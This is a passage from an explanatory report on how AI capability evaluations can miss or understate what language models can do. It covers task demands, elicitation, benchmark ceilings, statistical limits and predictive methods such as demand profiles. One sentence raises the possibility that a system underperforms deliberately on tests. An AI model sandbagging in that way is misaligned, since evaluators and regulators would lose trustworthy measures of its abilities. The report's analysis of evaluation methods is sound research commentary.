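Without food, the rats improved only somewhat over the first ten days. But on day 12, after a single rewarded trial, the third group did as well as the rats that had found food every day, and it continued to do so afterwards, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary of the data. The second group was the control. It had made as many visits, so it should have improved as sharply if practice alone were the cause. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the third group had learned the layout while there was no food, and used that knowledge only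 once food gave them a reason to.

One part of this conclusion, that the rats learned without reinforcement (roughly, reward), is open to dispute. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory psychology textbooks, counts it as an error to say that the experiments prove this beyond doubt. The rats may have found something other than food rewarding, such as getting out of the maze. But whatever the reason they learned, on day 10 they could do something that their record didn't show.

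A request plays the part for a language model that food played for the rats. The railway's model learned to translate in training, but the log will show no trace of this ability until somebody gives it a letter to translate. The railway's staff are in a harder position than Tolman and Honzik, who knew which ability to look for because they had built the maze. Nobody at the railway has a list of what the model might do. It might be able to guess from the wording of a complaint which part of the country the passenger grew up in, but no one would find out unless they thought to ask.

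Standard tests also miss abilities that their designers never imagined, because a benchmark contains only tasks that they thought of and knew how to mark. People who use a model for a long time without a fixed list of tasks sometimes find abilities that no one had planned to test.

### The product blocks the ability

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both from September 2026, are one model with different safeguards, so users of the two products observe different abilities. If one product completes a request every time and the other never does, under otherwise identical settings, the safeguards must explain the difference. A customer who used only the more restricted product could keep perfect records for a year and still miss abilities that the model has.

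Blocked requests can also lower test scores when refusals count as wrong answers. Suppose a test has 100 questions on computer security and a product's safeguards block 30 of them. If the model answers 63 of the other 70 correctly, its score is 63%. Without the safeguards, it might have scored anywhere from 63% to 93%, depending on how many of the blocked questions it would have answered correctly.

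Limits unrelated to safety can also hide what a system can do. If the railway's chatbot cut off every answer after 50 words, no passenger would get a whole letter translated, even if the company dropped its rule about sticking to timetables.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have older terms for the gap between what someone can do and what they actually do. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge underlying a capacity such as speaking English, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Someone who loses track of a long sentence and ends it with the wrong verb still knows English grammar.

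Performance can also exceed competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, give the examples of a student who passes a test by cheating and one who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. To avoid assuming that a machine "knows" anything, they define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

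Competence in this sense can extend beyond observable ability, which must be able to show itself under conditions people can achieve. Chomsky's view is that a speaker's grammar covers sentences a million words long, although nobody will ever follow a sentence of that length.

Critics of language models have often used the distinction to dismiss them. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes a common assumption that the models merely capture patterns of usage and that linguists can't learn anything from them about the competence behind human language. He thinks this assumption may be premature, because researchers can now control what a model learns from and alter its internal workings.

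Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily suspect that a model's good score conceals a lack of competence, but seldom that a bad score conceals competence, whereas psychologists take both possibilities seriously when they test people. Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between humans and machines should also distinguish performance from competence. A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's beliefs because the wording of the question confuses her, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, and a model can fail for equally irrelevant reasons.

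### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

The confusing question is a task demand, which is something a test requires that isn't part of the ability being tested. A long division problem written as a story about sharing sweets requires reading as well as arithmetic. Using bigger numbers would not add a task demand, because it makes the arithmetic itself harder.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, studied a demand that is easy to overlook because it comes with nearly every prompt. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects. The tester can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and measure the probabilities it assigns to "is" and "are" as the next word, or put the same words inside a question, such as which word is most likely to come next. The question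 also tests whether the model can interpret it and report on a piece of language, which Hu and Levy call metalinguistic judgment. A model that did this perfectly would give the same probabilities either way, but a real model may give different ones.

The choice of method mattered because researchers were drawing broad conclusions from models' answers to prompts. Dentella and colleagues (2023), for example, asked GPT-3 to judge whether unusual sentences were grammatical and concluded that it seriously misunderstood even common words.

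Hu and Levy ran four experiments.

| Task | Material | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a word | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 extracts from news articles | A high probability for the real last word |
| Comparing words | 395 pairs of sentences | After "The archer released the", a higher probability for "arrow" than for "interview" |
| Judging a sentence alone | 735 pairs, one sentence of each grammatical | Accepting "Every child has studied" and rejecting "Every child have studied" |
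| Comparing sentences | The same 735 pairs | Choosing the grammatical sentence when the prompt shows both |

They took the news extracts from one week in March 2023, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They tested three Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. For each task they read the probabilities directly and also tried three styles of prompt.

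The direct method gave the best results almost every time. In one of the few exceptions, the smallest Flan-T5 model predicted words best when the prompt was worded as an instruction. Prompted models that scored above chance did better when they saw both sentences together than when they judged each one alone. Hu and Levy also found that item-by-item agreement between the methods weakened as the task and the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction. They conclude that a failure under prompting isn't conclusive evidence that a model hasn't learned a rule of language.

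Developers train these models to predict the next word, which gives the direct method an advantage over prompting. That is a reason to prefer it for testing what a model has learned about grammar, even if the advantage seems unfair. The comparison is weaker as evidence about prompting in general, because Hu and Levy gave the models no worked examples and used only three kinds of prompt. They don't want researchers to abandon prompting, since it suits open-ended tasks that are hard to turn into a comparison of probabilities.

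One proposal is that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to strings of words, and its performance in what it does when prompted. The linguist Roni Katzir had earlier denied that this distinction applies to language models. A person who makes a grammatical mistake can correct it with more time, but Katzir held that extra time and resources do not help a language model, and that its failures are therefore failures of competence.

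The direct method also requires access that users may not have. OpenAI stopped letting users obtain arbitrary word probabilities from its model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. The model could still assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", but people outside the company had lost a way to observe it. Knowledge that appears in the probabilities but never in the output is, however, no use to the passenger who only wants a correct letter.

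### Why small models suffer more from task demands

Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when somebody names it, long before they can say the word. An experiment that required them to speak would therefore wrongly suggest that they know no words. Older children overcome such demands, and Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether more capable language models do too.

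They tested 13 models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Two of the abilities they tested were completing patterns of digits and resisting a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the coat costs $1.50, not $3. For these two abilities, they compared a demanding test, in which the model had to produce the answer, with one in which they only checked which of several given answers the model rated most probable. For two other abilities, predicting words and recognising grammatical sentences, they compared prompting the model with reading its probabilities directly, as Hu and Levy had done.

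They call the difference between a model's results on the easier and the more demanding version its demand gap. Measuring it in percentage points would make strong models look better than they should, since there is little room for a gap near 100%. For the three abilities they scored as right or wrong, Hu and Frank therefore used log odds, which for a success rate p are

ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose a small model is right 50% of the time when it has to write the answer and 70% when it only has to choose one, while a large model is right 90% and 95% of the time. The small model's log odds rise from 0 to 0.85, and the large model's rise from 2.20 to 2.94, a gap of about 0.75. The large model's gap is therefore a quarter as big as the small model's in percentage points but almost as big in log odds. For word prediction, where the result is itself a probability, the comparison used log probabilities.

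On all four abilities, the gap tended to shrink as models grew. The trend was statistically significant for digit patterns (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, only just, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for the questions with tempting answers. But for the Pythia models, the gap stayed fairly flat on several tasks. Hu and Frank speculate that this is because these models were trained on about a tenth as much text as the others.

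They then tested ten snapshots of one model, OLMo 7B, saved during its training. On both digit patterns and word prediction, the less demanding method detected the ability earlier. A researcher who used only the demanding method would have concluded that the ability appeared later than it did. The same mistake can affect claims that an ability "emerges" in models above a certain size, because the larger models may partly just be better at coping with the test.

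The evidence is less convincing for the questions with tempting answers, where removing a demand may also have removed part of the ability being tested. Hu and Frank counted a model as successful if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one. The smaller models did this slightly more often than not, but they gave much higher probabilities to odd answers that were neither correct nor tempting. This is weak evidence that they can reason past temptation, since a model with no grasp of the problem could also happen to rank the correct $1.50 above the tempting $3.

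Giving a model a list of answers doesn't always help. A 2024 study by West and colleagues found that models often did better at producing answers than at choosing between them. Hu and Frank suggest this may be because the study's wrong options were deliberately hard to rule out. They also admit their idea of a task demand is informal. They classed a method as less demanding if it resembled the model's training or narrowed the possible answers, without measuring what happened inside the network.

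Later research has extended the point to harder abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites work by Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) on base models, which developers have trained to continue text but not yet to answer questions. Such a model may be unable to reply in the format a false-belief test requires, yet show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to alternative endings. The largest models of 2026 are unlikely to have difficulty with the grammar prompts of 2023, but a test that requires a week's work in an unfamiliar file system makes new demands.

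### Unequal tests for people and machines

A test that is reasonable on its own can still be unfair as a comparison. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) compared people with language models on sentences that contain clauses within clauses. In "The dogs that the man near the houses feeds are noisy", the verb "are" has to agree with "dogs", although two other nouns and another verb separate them. People did better than the models on the hardest of these sentences.

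Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received much instruction, training and feedback before they started, while the models had received only the test sentences. Millière and Rathkopf report that when he repeated the test with a few examples in the prompts, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tried on human subjects. His reanalysis of the human results suggested that people may have done no better than chance on the difficult sentences at the start of the experiment.

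The examples presumably taught the models what the experimenter wanted, as the training did for the people. They are unlikely to have taught the grammar, because a handful of sentences contains very little of it, and the models handled structures more complex than those in the original test. But the result doesn't show that models and people process such sentences in the same way. They had also read very different amounts of text beforehand, and Lampinen could match only the conditions inside the experiment.

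Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence. They distinguish this from "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model's success doesn't count unless the model uses a human method. Their example is a model that learns a general procedure for addition different from the one people use. If the procedure works on new sums, the model is competent at addition in a way that a giant table of memorised sums would not be.

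Research on vision has had similar problems. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) shows in one case study how a human point of view can bias the interpretation of results. Another case study, on visual reasoning, found that feedback mechanisms might not be necessary for the task, although earlier work had suggested they were. An evaluator who assumed feedback was necessary would have concluded, without testing, that any system lacking it could not do the task.

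### The conditions are poor

Some failures disappear when the model gets more time, better wording or suitable tools. In the best-known early demonstration, Kojima and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic questions. An OpenAI model's score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of simple word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set. The added sentence contains no arithmetic, so it can't have supplied the ability to solve the problems.

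Millière and Rathkopf attribute the effect to removing a computational bottleneck. A standard language model does a limited amount of computation for each word-piece it writes, and theoretical work suggests that many problems with a long sequence of steps need more than that. If the model writes down intermediate results, it can do more computation with each added word-piece and use what it has already written. A student who can't do a sum in her head may succeed at once with pen and paper for much the same reason.

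Extra time and resources help a model that reasons in writing, which is a problem for Katzir's argument. He was right that the network and the preceding text together determine the model's probabilities for the next word, but written reasoning changes the preceding text.

Developers have since built the technique into their models, and evaluators can vary how much of it a model uses. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) found that letting a model reason at greater length raised its scores on difficult math and science tests. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that can reason without putting its reasoning into words, by passing its internal state through the same part of the network repeatedly before answering. The tester sets the number of passes.

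Millière and Rathkopf describe a model filling the gap in a sentence about someone who wanted to make lamps by putting glow sticks into jars, but had to buy bigger jars because the ____ were too large. After a few passes the model rated "jars" as more probable, but after more passes it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The network and the question were the same throughout, so a tester who stopped early would have recorded a failure at something the model could do.

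In 2024, METR tried to compare gains from better elicitation with gains from better models. In its tests, the further training OpenAI gave GPT-4 after its first release improved the model's performance as an agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools) about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did. The tools and scaffolding METR added had a smaller effect. The comparison doesn't measure elicitation alone, because OpenAI's further training may have taught the model new abilities as well as bringing out existing ones. But it does mean that test results from the day a model is released may be badly out of date within a year, even if the model is never retrained from scratch.

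Such effects have persisted as models have improved. In July 2026, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings in the harness. The effects are easiest to see on tasks near the limit of what a model can do, because better conditions can't raise a score much if it is already close to 100% under poor ones. Evaluators also care most about tasks near that limit.

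### The test runs out of hard tasks

A model can pass nearly every task on a test and still have shown only part of its ability. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, it could say only that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was "at least 16 hours". METR had few tasks that long, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

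To see why a few long tasks aren't enough, suppose that a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^0.6),

where h is the model's 50% horizon. This is the same kind of curve as METR uses, and the exponent is close to the one implied by its figures for Claude Opus 4.6. On tasks of 16 hours, a model with a horizon of 32 hours would succeed 60% of the time. A model with a horizon of 100 hours would succeed 75% of the time. If the test contained ten such tasks, evaluators would expect six successes from the weaker model and seven or eight from the stronger one. Luck could easily produce a difference of that size, so the results would hardly distinguish a model that can do four days' work from one that can do two and a half weeks' work, counting eight hours to the day.

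Adding 100-hour tasks would separate the two models better, since the weaker one would complete about a third of them and the stronger one half. But each human attempt at such a task would take one of METR's paid professionals more than two working weeks, so models can improve faster than people can extend the test.

A ceiling, unlike a refusal or a confusing prompt, produces no failures to investigate. A result reported as "at least 16 hours" gives readers some warning that the true figure could be higher. A score of 99% mainly reflects how easy the test was, but a reader who sees only the score may take it as a measure of how good the model is.

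### When an unfair test excuses a failure

Because a system may also underperform deliberately, there seems to be an excuse for every failure. If a model can't redesign the railway's timetable, its developer can blame the wording of the request, then the time limit, then the missing tools. Once the evaluators have fixed all of these, the developer can think of something else. A claim of ability would be worthless if no result could count against it.

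In discussing Hu and Frank's grammar test, Millière and Rathkopf allow task demands to excuse a failure only under two conditions. The demand has to make performance worse, which evaluators can check by removing it, and it has to be conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Having to answer "1" or "2" to a question about sentences meets the second condition, since a system could be sensitive to grammar without being able to answer questions about it. In a test of redesigning a timetable, having to keep two trains off the same stretch of track does not meet it, because that is part of the ability being tested.

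A dispute about analogies shows that independence can be hard to judge. In 2023, Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (The last letter moves on two places, so the answer is MNQ.) Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave models similar puzzles with the alphabet in a scrambled order, and their performance fell. They took this as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy.

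Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models did badly without a tool such as a program for running code. They think the models recognized the analogy but miscounted. Millière and Rathkopf are sympathetic to this view, and add that people also have to keep track of positions but can look back at the scrambled alphabet as they go.

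The reply is more than an excuse because it can be tested. If counting was the obstacle, a model that can run code to count should do well on the scrambled puzzles, and if it still fails, the reply is wrong. Even a success would leave some room for argument, since Lewis and Mitchell could say that anyone who really grasps an analogy can apply it to a new alphabet without outside help. The two sides would then disagree about what "reasoning by analogy" should mean, which no further test could settle.

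Millière and Rathkopf also suggest looking at where a failure comes from. When a system succeeds at a task, certain parts and operations explain its success. A failure that arises in those parts counts against the ability, but one that arises elsewhere means the test has imposed an extra demand on that system, even if people would find the demand trivial.

They conclude that successes and failures are both "defeasible evidence", which further findings can overturn. Failing an unfair test is still some evidence that a model lacks the ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators think a model is equally likely to have an ability or lack it. On a poor test, a model with the ability fails 60% of the time, and a model without it fails 95% of the time. After one failure, the probability that the model has the ability falls from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.95), or about 39%. The evaluators then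 repair the test, so that a model with the ability would fail only 10% of the time. If the model fails again, the probability drops to about 6%. The developer can still blame another obstacle, but that excuse becomes less believable each time evaluators remove an obstacle and the model does no better.

Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct way to find out whether something other than a lack of competence caused a failure is to look inside the model. They describe research by Nanda and colleagues (2022) on a small network that learned modular addition, which works like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 makes 2. During training the network memorised the sums it had seen. It also developed a general method for solving any sum, but for a while the memorised answers interfered with its results on new ones. Its scores improved fully only after later training removed the memorised answers.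 Someone who judged by the scores alone might have concluded that the network had only memorised sums, but the researchers could show that the general method was already there by examining the network's internal computations.

That is a strong answer for a small network doing one kind of sum. For larger models, *Agentic Large Language Models* describes two steps. First, researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to detect whether a piece of information is present in a model's internal activity. But a powerful probe may learn to do the task itself, and the model may not use the information even if it is present. So researchers also change the internal activity and check whether the output changes accordingly. Evidence from this second step is still rare, partly because it requires access to the weights, which restricts most of the research to small models and narrow tasks.

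Developers of the largest commercial models can do this research on their own systems, but outsiders then have trouble checking it. A developer may also prefer one answer. It gains by calling a test unfair if its model has failed at something customers would pay for, but it has a strong incentive to accept the result if the model has failed to help with a cyberattack. In that case, the regulator should ask whether the wording, the time limit or the tools explain the failure.

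## What tested abilities tell us about untested ones

Saying that the railway's language model can redesign the timetable means that it would do so reliably under some set of permitted conditions. Evaluators can prove this by finding one such set. If the model nearly always produces a workable timetable with a particular prompt and harness, and its successes aren't coincidental, it has the ability, no matter how many other prompts fail. To refute the claim, evaluators would have to rule out every permitted combination of prompt, harness and time limit, and there are far too many to try.

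Claims about what a system *always* does, by contrast, are easy to refute and hard to prove. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* asks what we should think of the chess computer Deep Blue if it could defeat a world champion but lose to an amateur. The loss would refute the claim that Deep Blue beats every amateur, but not the claim that it can beat a world champion. People who argue about an AI system's strange mistakes often confuse claims about what it always does with claims about what it can do.

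A claim that a system has an ability is easier to refute when it permits fewer conditions. For the railway's product as sold, only the passenger's wording can vary, so evaluators can test most of what passengers are likely to type. If the claim allowed months of further training, no number of failures would be enough to refute it.

Evaluators can sometimes show that a system lacks an ability without testing it. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026), a mathematical preprint, proves that if two equally common situations look identical to a system but require opposite answers, no amount of reasoning can raise its average accuracy above 50%. Suppose a bridge closure would cancel the 9.14, and a passenger asks a model with no live information whether it is running today. The prompt is the same whether or not the bridge is closed, so the model can't answer differently in the two cases. A better prompt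 can't help unless it contains news of the bridge. The proof covers every way of reasoning because it depends only on the information the system receives. Nobody has a proof like this for most abilities, so evaluators have to draw conclusions from failed attempts.

### What a run of failures shows

Suppose evaluators ask the model for a new timetable 60 times and never get a workable one. If the model's success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. For a success rate of 5%, that is only 4.6%, so the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%. After n failures and no successes, the upper limit is

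1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n for large n. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the limit, the evaluators would see nothing but failures less than one time in 20.

| Attempts, all failures | Success rate is below (95% confidence) | Chance that a model with a 1% success rate fails every time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 55% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Practically zero |

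A model that succeeds 1% of the time is therefore more likely than not to fail all 60 attempts, but it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300. The railway may have little use for a planner with that success rate, but it may be enough for someone who wants a working cyberattack and can check each attempt automatically. Evaluators who want to rule out such an attack need to make about as many attempts as the attacker could.

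The same arithmetic gives a lower limit after a run of successes. If the model succeeds 60 times out of 60, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is above about 95%. To show that it is above 98%, the level METR mentions for tasks where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, the model would have to succeed 149 times in a row.

These limits apply only to the conditions the evaluators used. Suppose one prompt in 20 would bring out the ability every time, and the others never would. If the evaluators choose six prompts at random and try each of them ten times, there is a 74% chance that they will miss the ability. If they choose 60 different prompts at random and try each once, the chance falls to 4.6%, although the number of attempts is the same. But nobody has a complete list of possible prompts to draw from at random. Evaluators choose the prompts they think of, and these may not include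 one that works.

Evaluators cannot test everything a general system might do. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* points out that people can combine tasks in arbitrary ways, such as asking for the solution to an equation in the form of a Latin poem. Evaluators therefore have to predict how a system will do on some tasks from its results on others.

### Common factors and capability indices

The simplest prediction is that a model that has done well on past tests will do well on the next one. Psychologists make similar predictions about people, because someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others. They call the common factor behind these correlations g, though they disagree about whether it is a real capacity or only a useful summary of the scores.

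Researchers have looked for something similar in language models using factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining many correlated scores by a few hidden quantities. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise two such studies in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026). Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić and colleagues found a single general factor. The studies took place only a few months apart, and Zhou and colleagues think the results differ mainly because the studies used different samples of models.

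Capability indices rely on the same correlations. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model. Such a number can predict an untested result. Under the capability formula from earlier in the report, with a = 1, a model that scores 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 0 has a capability of about 1. We would expect it to score 27% on a benchmark of difficulty 2, even if nobody has run that test.

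This works only if the new benchmark is related to capability in the same way as the old ones. A common factor describes how models differ from each other. Newer models tend to be larger and to have had more of nearly every kind of training, so their scores on different benchmarks rise together. It doesn't follow that the abilities are connected inside any one model. If the railway fine-tuned its model on Welsh letters, the model's Welsh might improve while its arithmetic stayed the same.

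Test difficulty also affects the correlations. If every model scores 99% on a spelling test, those scores can hardly correlate with scores on other tests, however closely spelling is tied to other abilities. Zhou and colleagues note that correlations between tests appear when the questions range widely enough in difficulty to separate the people or models taking them. A study that finds no common factor may therefore have used tests that were too easy or too hard.

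Ruan and colleagues estimated hidden capabilities from benchmark scores and related them to the amount of computation used in training. They could then predict a new model's overall score on a benchmark, provided they had already studied the model's family and analysed the benchmark. According to Zhou and colleagues, the two factor studies offer only a qualitative estimate for new tasks. Zhou and colleagues recommend a rival method, but the limitation is real, because factor analysis starts from a table of scores and a task that no model has attempted has no scores.

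### Demand profiles

People can describe what a new task requires before any model attempts it, and Zhou and colleagues, including José Hernández-Orallo, use such descriptions to make predictions. They treat tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as constructs, which are properties that can't be observed directly but explain what people observe. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* gives gravity and motivation as examples, and says that one important test of a construct is how well it predicts later results. Another is whether the measurement still works on a different kind of subject. For example, a dog would score zero on a written intelligence test at least partly because dogs can't read.

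The method has three steps: rate what each task demands, infer a model's level on each ability from its successes and failures, and compare the two for a new task. Suppose there are only three scales, each running from 0 to 5, with these invented ratings:

| | Verbal comprehension | Specialist knowledge | Quantitative reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a timetable question | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Translating a letter | 3 | 2 | 0 |
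| Redesigning the timetable | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| The model's level | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |

A model's level in an ability is the demand at which it succeeds half the time. This model's levels are all well above what translating a letter requires, so it will probably succeed at that. It has enough verbal ability and knowledge to redesign the timetable, but its quantitative reasoning is one level too low. The capability formula, again with *a* set to 1, gives it a 27% chance of meeting that demand. Unlike a single score, the profile also suggests that if the model fails, weak quantitative reasoning is the likely reason.

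Evaluators could not have filled in the bottom row from the railway's logs, because timetable questions are all at level 1 and the model gets them right. They would have to find tasks hard enough that the model fails some of them.

The prediction also depends on whether one ability can make up for another. We can recognise someone by their voice if we can't see their face clearly. If the model could make up for weak quantitative reasoning by writing and running a program, a prediction of 27% would be too low.

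#### How Zhou and colleagues rate tasks and models

The ADeLe system has 18 scales for a task's demands and a nineteenth for how hard the answer is to guess. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds, as well as several kinds of knowledge. According to *Scales++* (2025), GPT-4o rates each task from 0 to 5 on each scale using detailed written instructions.

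A task is at level l if a sample of 10^l people would have more than a 95% chance of including at least one who got it right. The calculation is the same as for repeated attempts, but with people in place of attempts. About a quarter of people could do a level 1 task, and about three in a thousand could do a level 3 task.

Nineteen dimensions with six levels each give about 600 trillion (6^19) possible profiles, so nobody could test a model on all of them. Zhou and colleagues have more than 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks, and nearly all make several demands. To isolate one ability at a given level, they use only questions where no other demand exceeds that level. For example, to test how well a model identifies relevant information at level 2, they keep a question about population because none of its demands exceeds 2, but leave out a question about a 58-year-old man because it also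 requires level 5 knowledge of applied science.

They then fit a curve to the success rates at levels 1 to 5, assuming that success falls to zero by an imaginary level 20. Their charts allow for abilities up to 8, but they have no questions rated above 5, so any ability level above that is extrapolated from the curve and that assumption.

#### How accurate the predictions are

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program to predict individual results for each of 15 language models, from OpenAI's early Babbage-002 to its reasoning model o1. Each program was trained on the ratings and on one model's successes and failures. They measured accuracy by AUROC, which is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

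These are the results for five OpenAI models, using a reduced version of the program that has only six of the 19 ratings:

| Model | Questions answered correctly | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, unfamiliar tasks | AUROC, unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage-002 | 10% | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| o1-mini | 77% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
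| o1 | 84% | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

Leaving out the other 13 ratings generally lowered the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03 on average. The predicted probabilities were also fairly close to the real success rates. For GPT-4o, they were off by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and six on unfamiliar benchmarks.

The program therefore predicts far better than chance on unseen benchmarks, but it still makes many mistakes. Microsoft's *ADeLe* presents the method as a way to predict and explain performance on new tasks, and these results support that claim for tasks like the ones tested. The paper's conclusion, quoted in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, calls the method "comprehensive". That is harder to defend, because the benchmarks consist of material such as law school admission questions, school mathematics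 and date arithmetic. An unfamiliar benchmark of this kind is much closer to the familiar ones than a month of running a railway would be. The models in the table are also old by now, and testing more capable ones would require questions above level 5.

Some of the predictions' accuracy has little to do with ability. Zhou and colleagues also trained a program on just three ratings: how unusual a question is, how long it takes, and how hard its answer is to guess. It still predicted fairly well. They conclude that popular benchmarks partly measure things they aren't meant to measure, such as whether a model has seen similar questions in training. By contrast, marking errors and imperfect ratings make good predictions look worse than they were.

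### Guaranteed limits on untested performance

A prediction from a factor or a profile can be completely wrong. In a preprint, Liu examines when tests can provide guaranteed limits instead. The tests place the set of things a system can do within a fixed budget of time, computing or money between an inner and an outer region. The inner region contains what evaluators have got the system to do, and the outer region contains everything they haven't ruled out, so any untested ability lies in the gap.

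Suppose the railway wants the model to translate French and German letters, and has to choose the prompt before it knows which language a letter will be in. With one prompt, the model gets 90% of the French letters and 40% of the German ones right. With another, it gets 50% of the French and 80% of the German right. The inner region consists of these two results and any mixture the railway could get by choosing between the prompts at random.

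To define the outer region, the evaluators need to know that no permitted prompt would do much better than those they have tried. Suppose they are sure that their best scores for French letters, for German letters and for the average of the two are each within two points of the best possible. The best average so far is 65%. The outer region then includes every combination with at most 92% for French, 82% for German and 67% for the average.

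The railway now decides that French letters matter twice as much as German ones, and nobody has tested the model on this goal. The first prompt scores (2 × 90 + 40)/3, or 73.3%, so the model can do at least that well. The best combination in the outer region is 92% for French and 42% for German, which scores 75.3%. The model's best possible score is therefore between 73.3% and 75.3%. Without the limit on the average, the upper bound would have been 88.7%, so a well-chosen extra test can narrow the range greatly.

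Liu proves that this works in general, but only under strong assumptions. Evaluators have to list a finite number of situations and responses in advance. A "new task" then means a new goal for the same situations, such as giving more weight to French, and the proof doesn't cover Spanish letters. The evaluators' results also have to be close to the best the system can do. If some untried prompt would get 99% of the French letters right, the upper limit of 92% is wrong, though the lower limits still hold. Evaluators therefore can't use Liu's proof to find out whether they have missed a hidden ability, because it assumes that their elicitation has already nearly succeeded.

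The number of tests can also be enormous. For ten situations with two possible responses each, and a tolerance of 0.1 on Liu's measure of distance, Liu proves that about 3.5 × 10^22 tests are sufficient. Fewer might be enough, but there is also a proven minimum, which for ten such situations grows about 23-fold each time evaluators halve a small tolerance.

Liu also works out how much tests can reveal about situations they don't cover, for questions with two possible responses. Suppose 50 standard questions make up 80% of the railway's requests, and the rest are all rare. Even if evaluators learn exactly how the system responds to the 50, their estimate of its behaviour could still be wrong by 10% on average, which is half of the remaining 20%. If no request ever recurs exactly, the worst-case error is one half after any finite number of tests, the same as if evaluators ran no tests and gave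 each response a 50% chance.

This result allows a system's behaviour on one request to be unrelated to its behaviour on the next. Real models aren't like that, so the result is less discouraging than it sounds. A model that has translated 500 French letters well will very probably translate the 501st well too. But the result does show that tests alone can't justify this prediction. Evaluators also need some reason to believe that the tasks are connected.

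The same caution applies to tests of an older version of a system. Liu proves that, for a given budget, a new version does at least as well as the old one on every task only if it can still do everything the old one could do within that budget. An upgrade may increase what a model could eventually do but make it worse under a time limit. For example, a new version of the railway's chatbot might reason for a minute before translating, and so fail if passengers must get an answer within ten seconds.

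### Strange intelligence

We predict what other people can do from a lifetime's experience of which human abilities go together. Someone who can prove theorems can almost certainly count the chairs in a room. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that we can't rely on this experience when we judge AI. They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines abilities far above ours with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes in the same subject. AI systems differ from human brains in structure and history, so they should have different strengths and blind spots.

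Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information. It is more general if it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Like Legg and Hutter, they count success in many environments, but they think any way of adding up the results would be arbitrary. If one formula gave a system an intelligence of 3.56, another formula that is about equally plausible would give a very different number.

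Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but this proves less than it seems to. In people, a high score may go with a wider set of abilities, although some critics doubt even this. Any such link would depend on how abilities are connected in humans, and a model's score on the same puzzles doesn't show that its abilities are connected in the same way. Melanie Mitchell adds, in *Jagged Intelligence* in The Yale Review, that tests for people are designed on the assumption that the person taking them hasn't memorised a large part of the internet.

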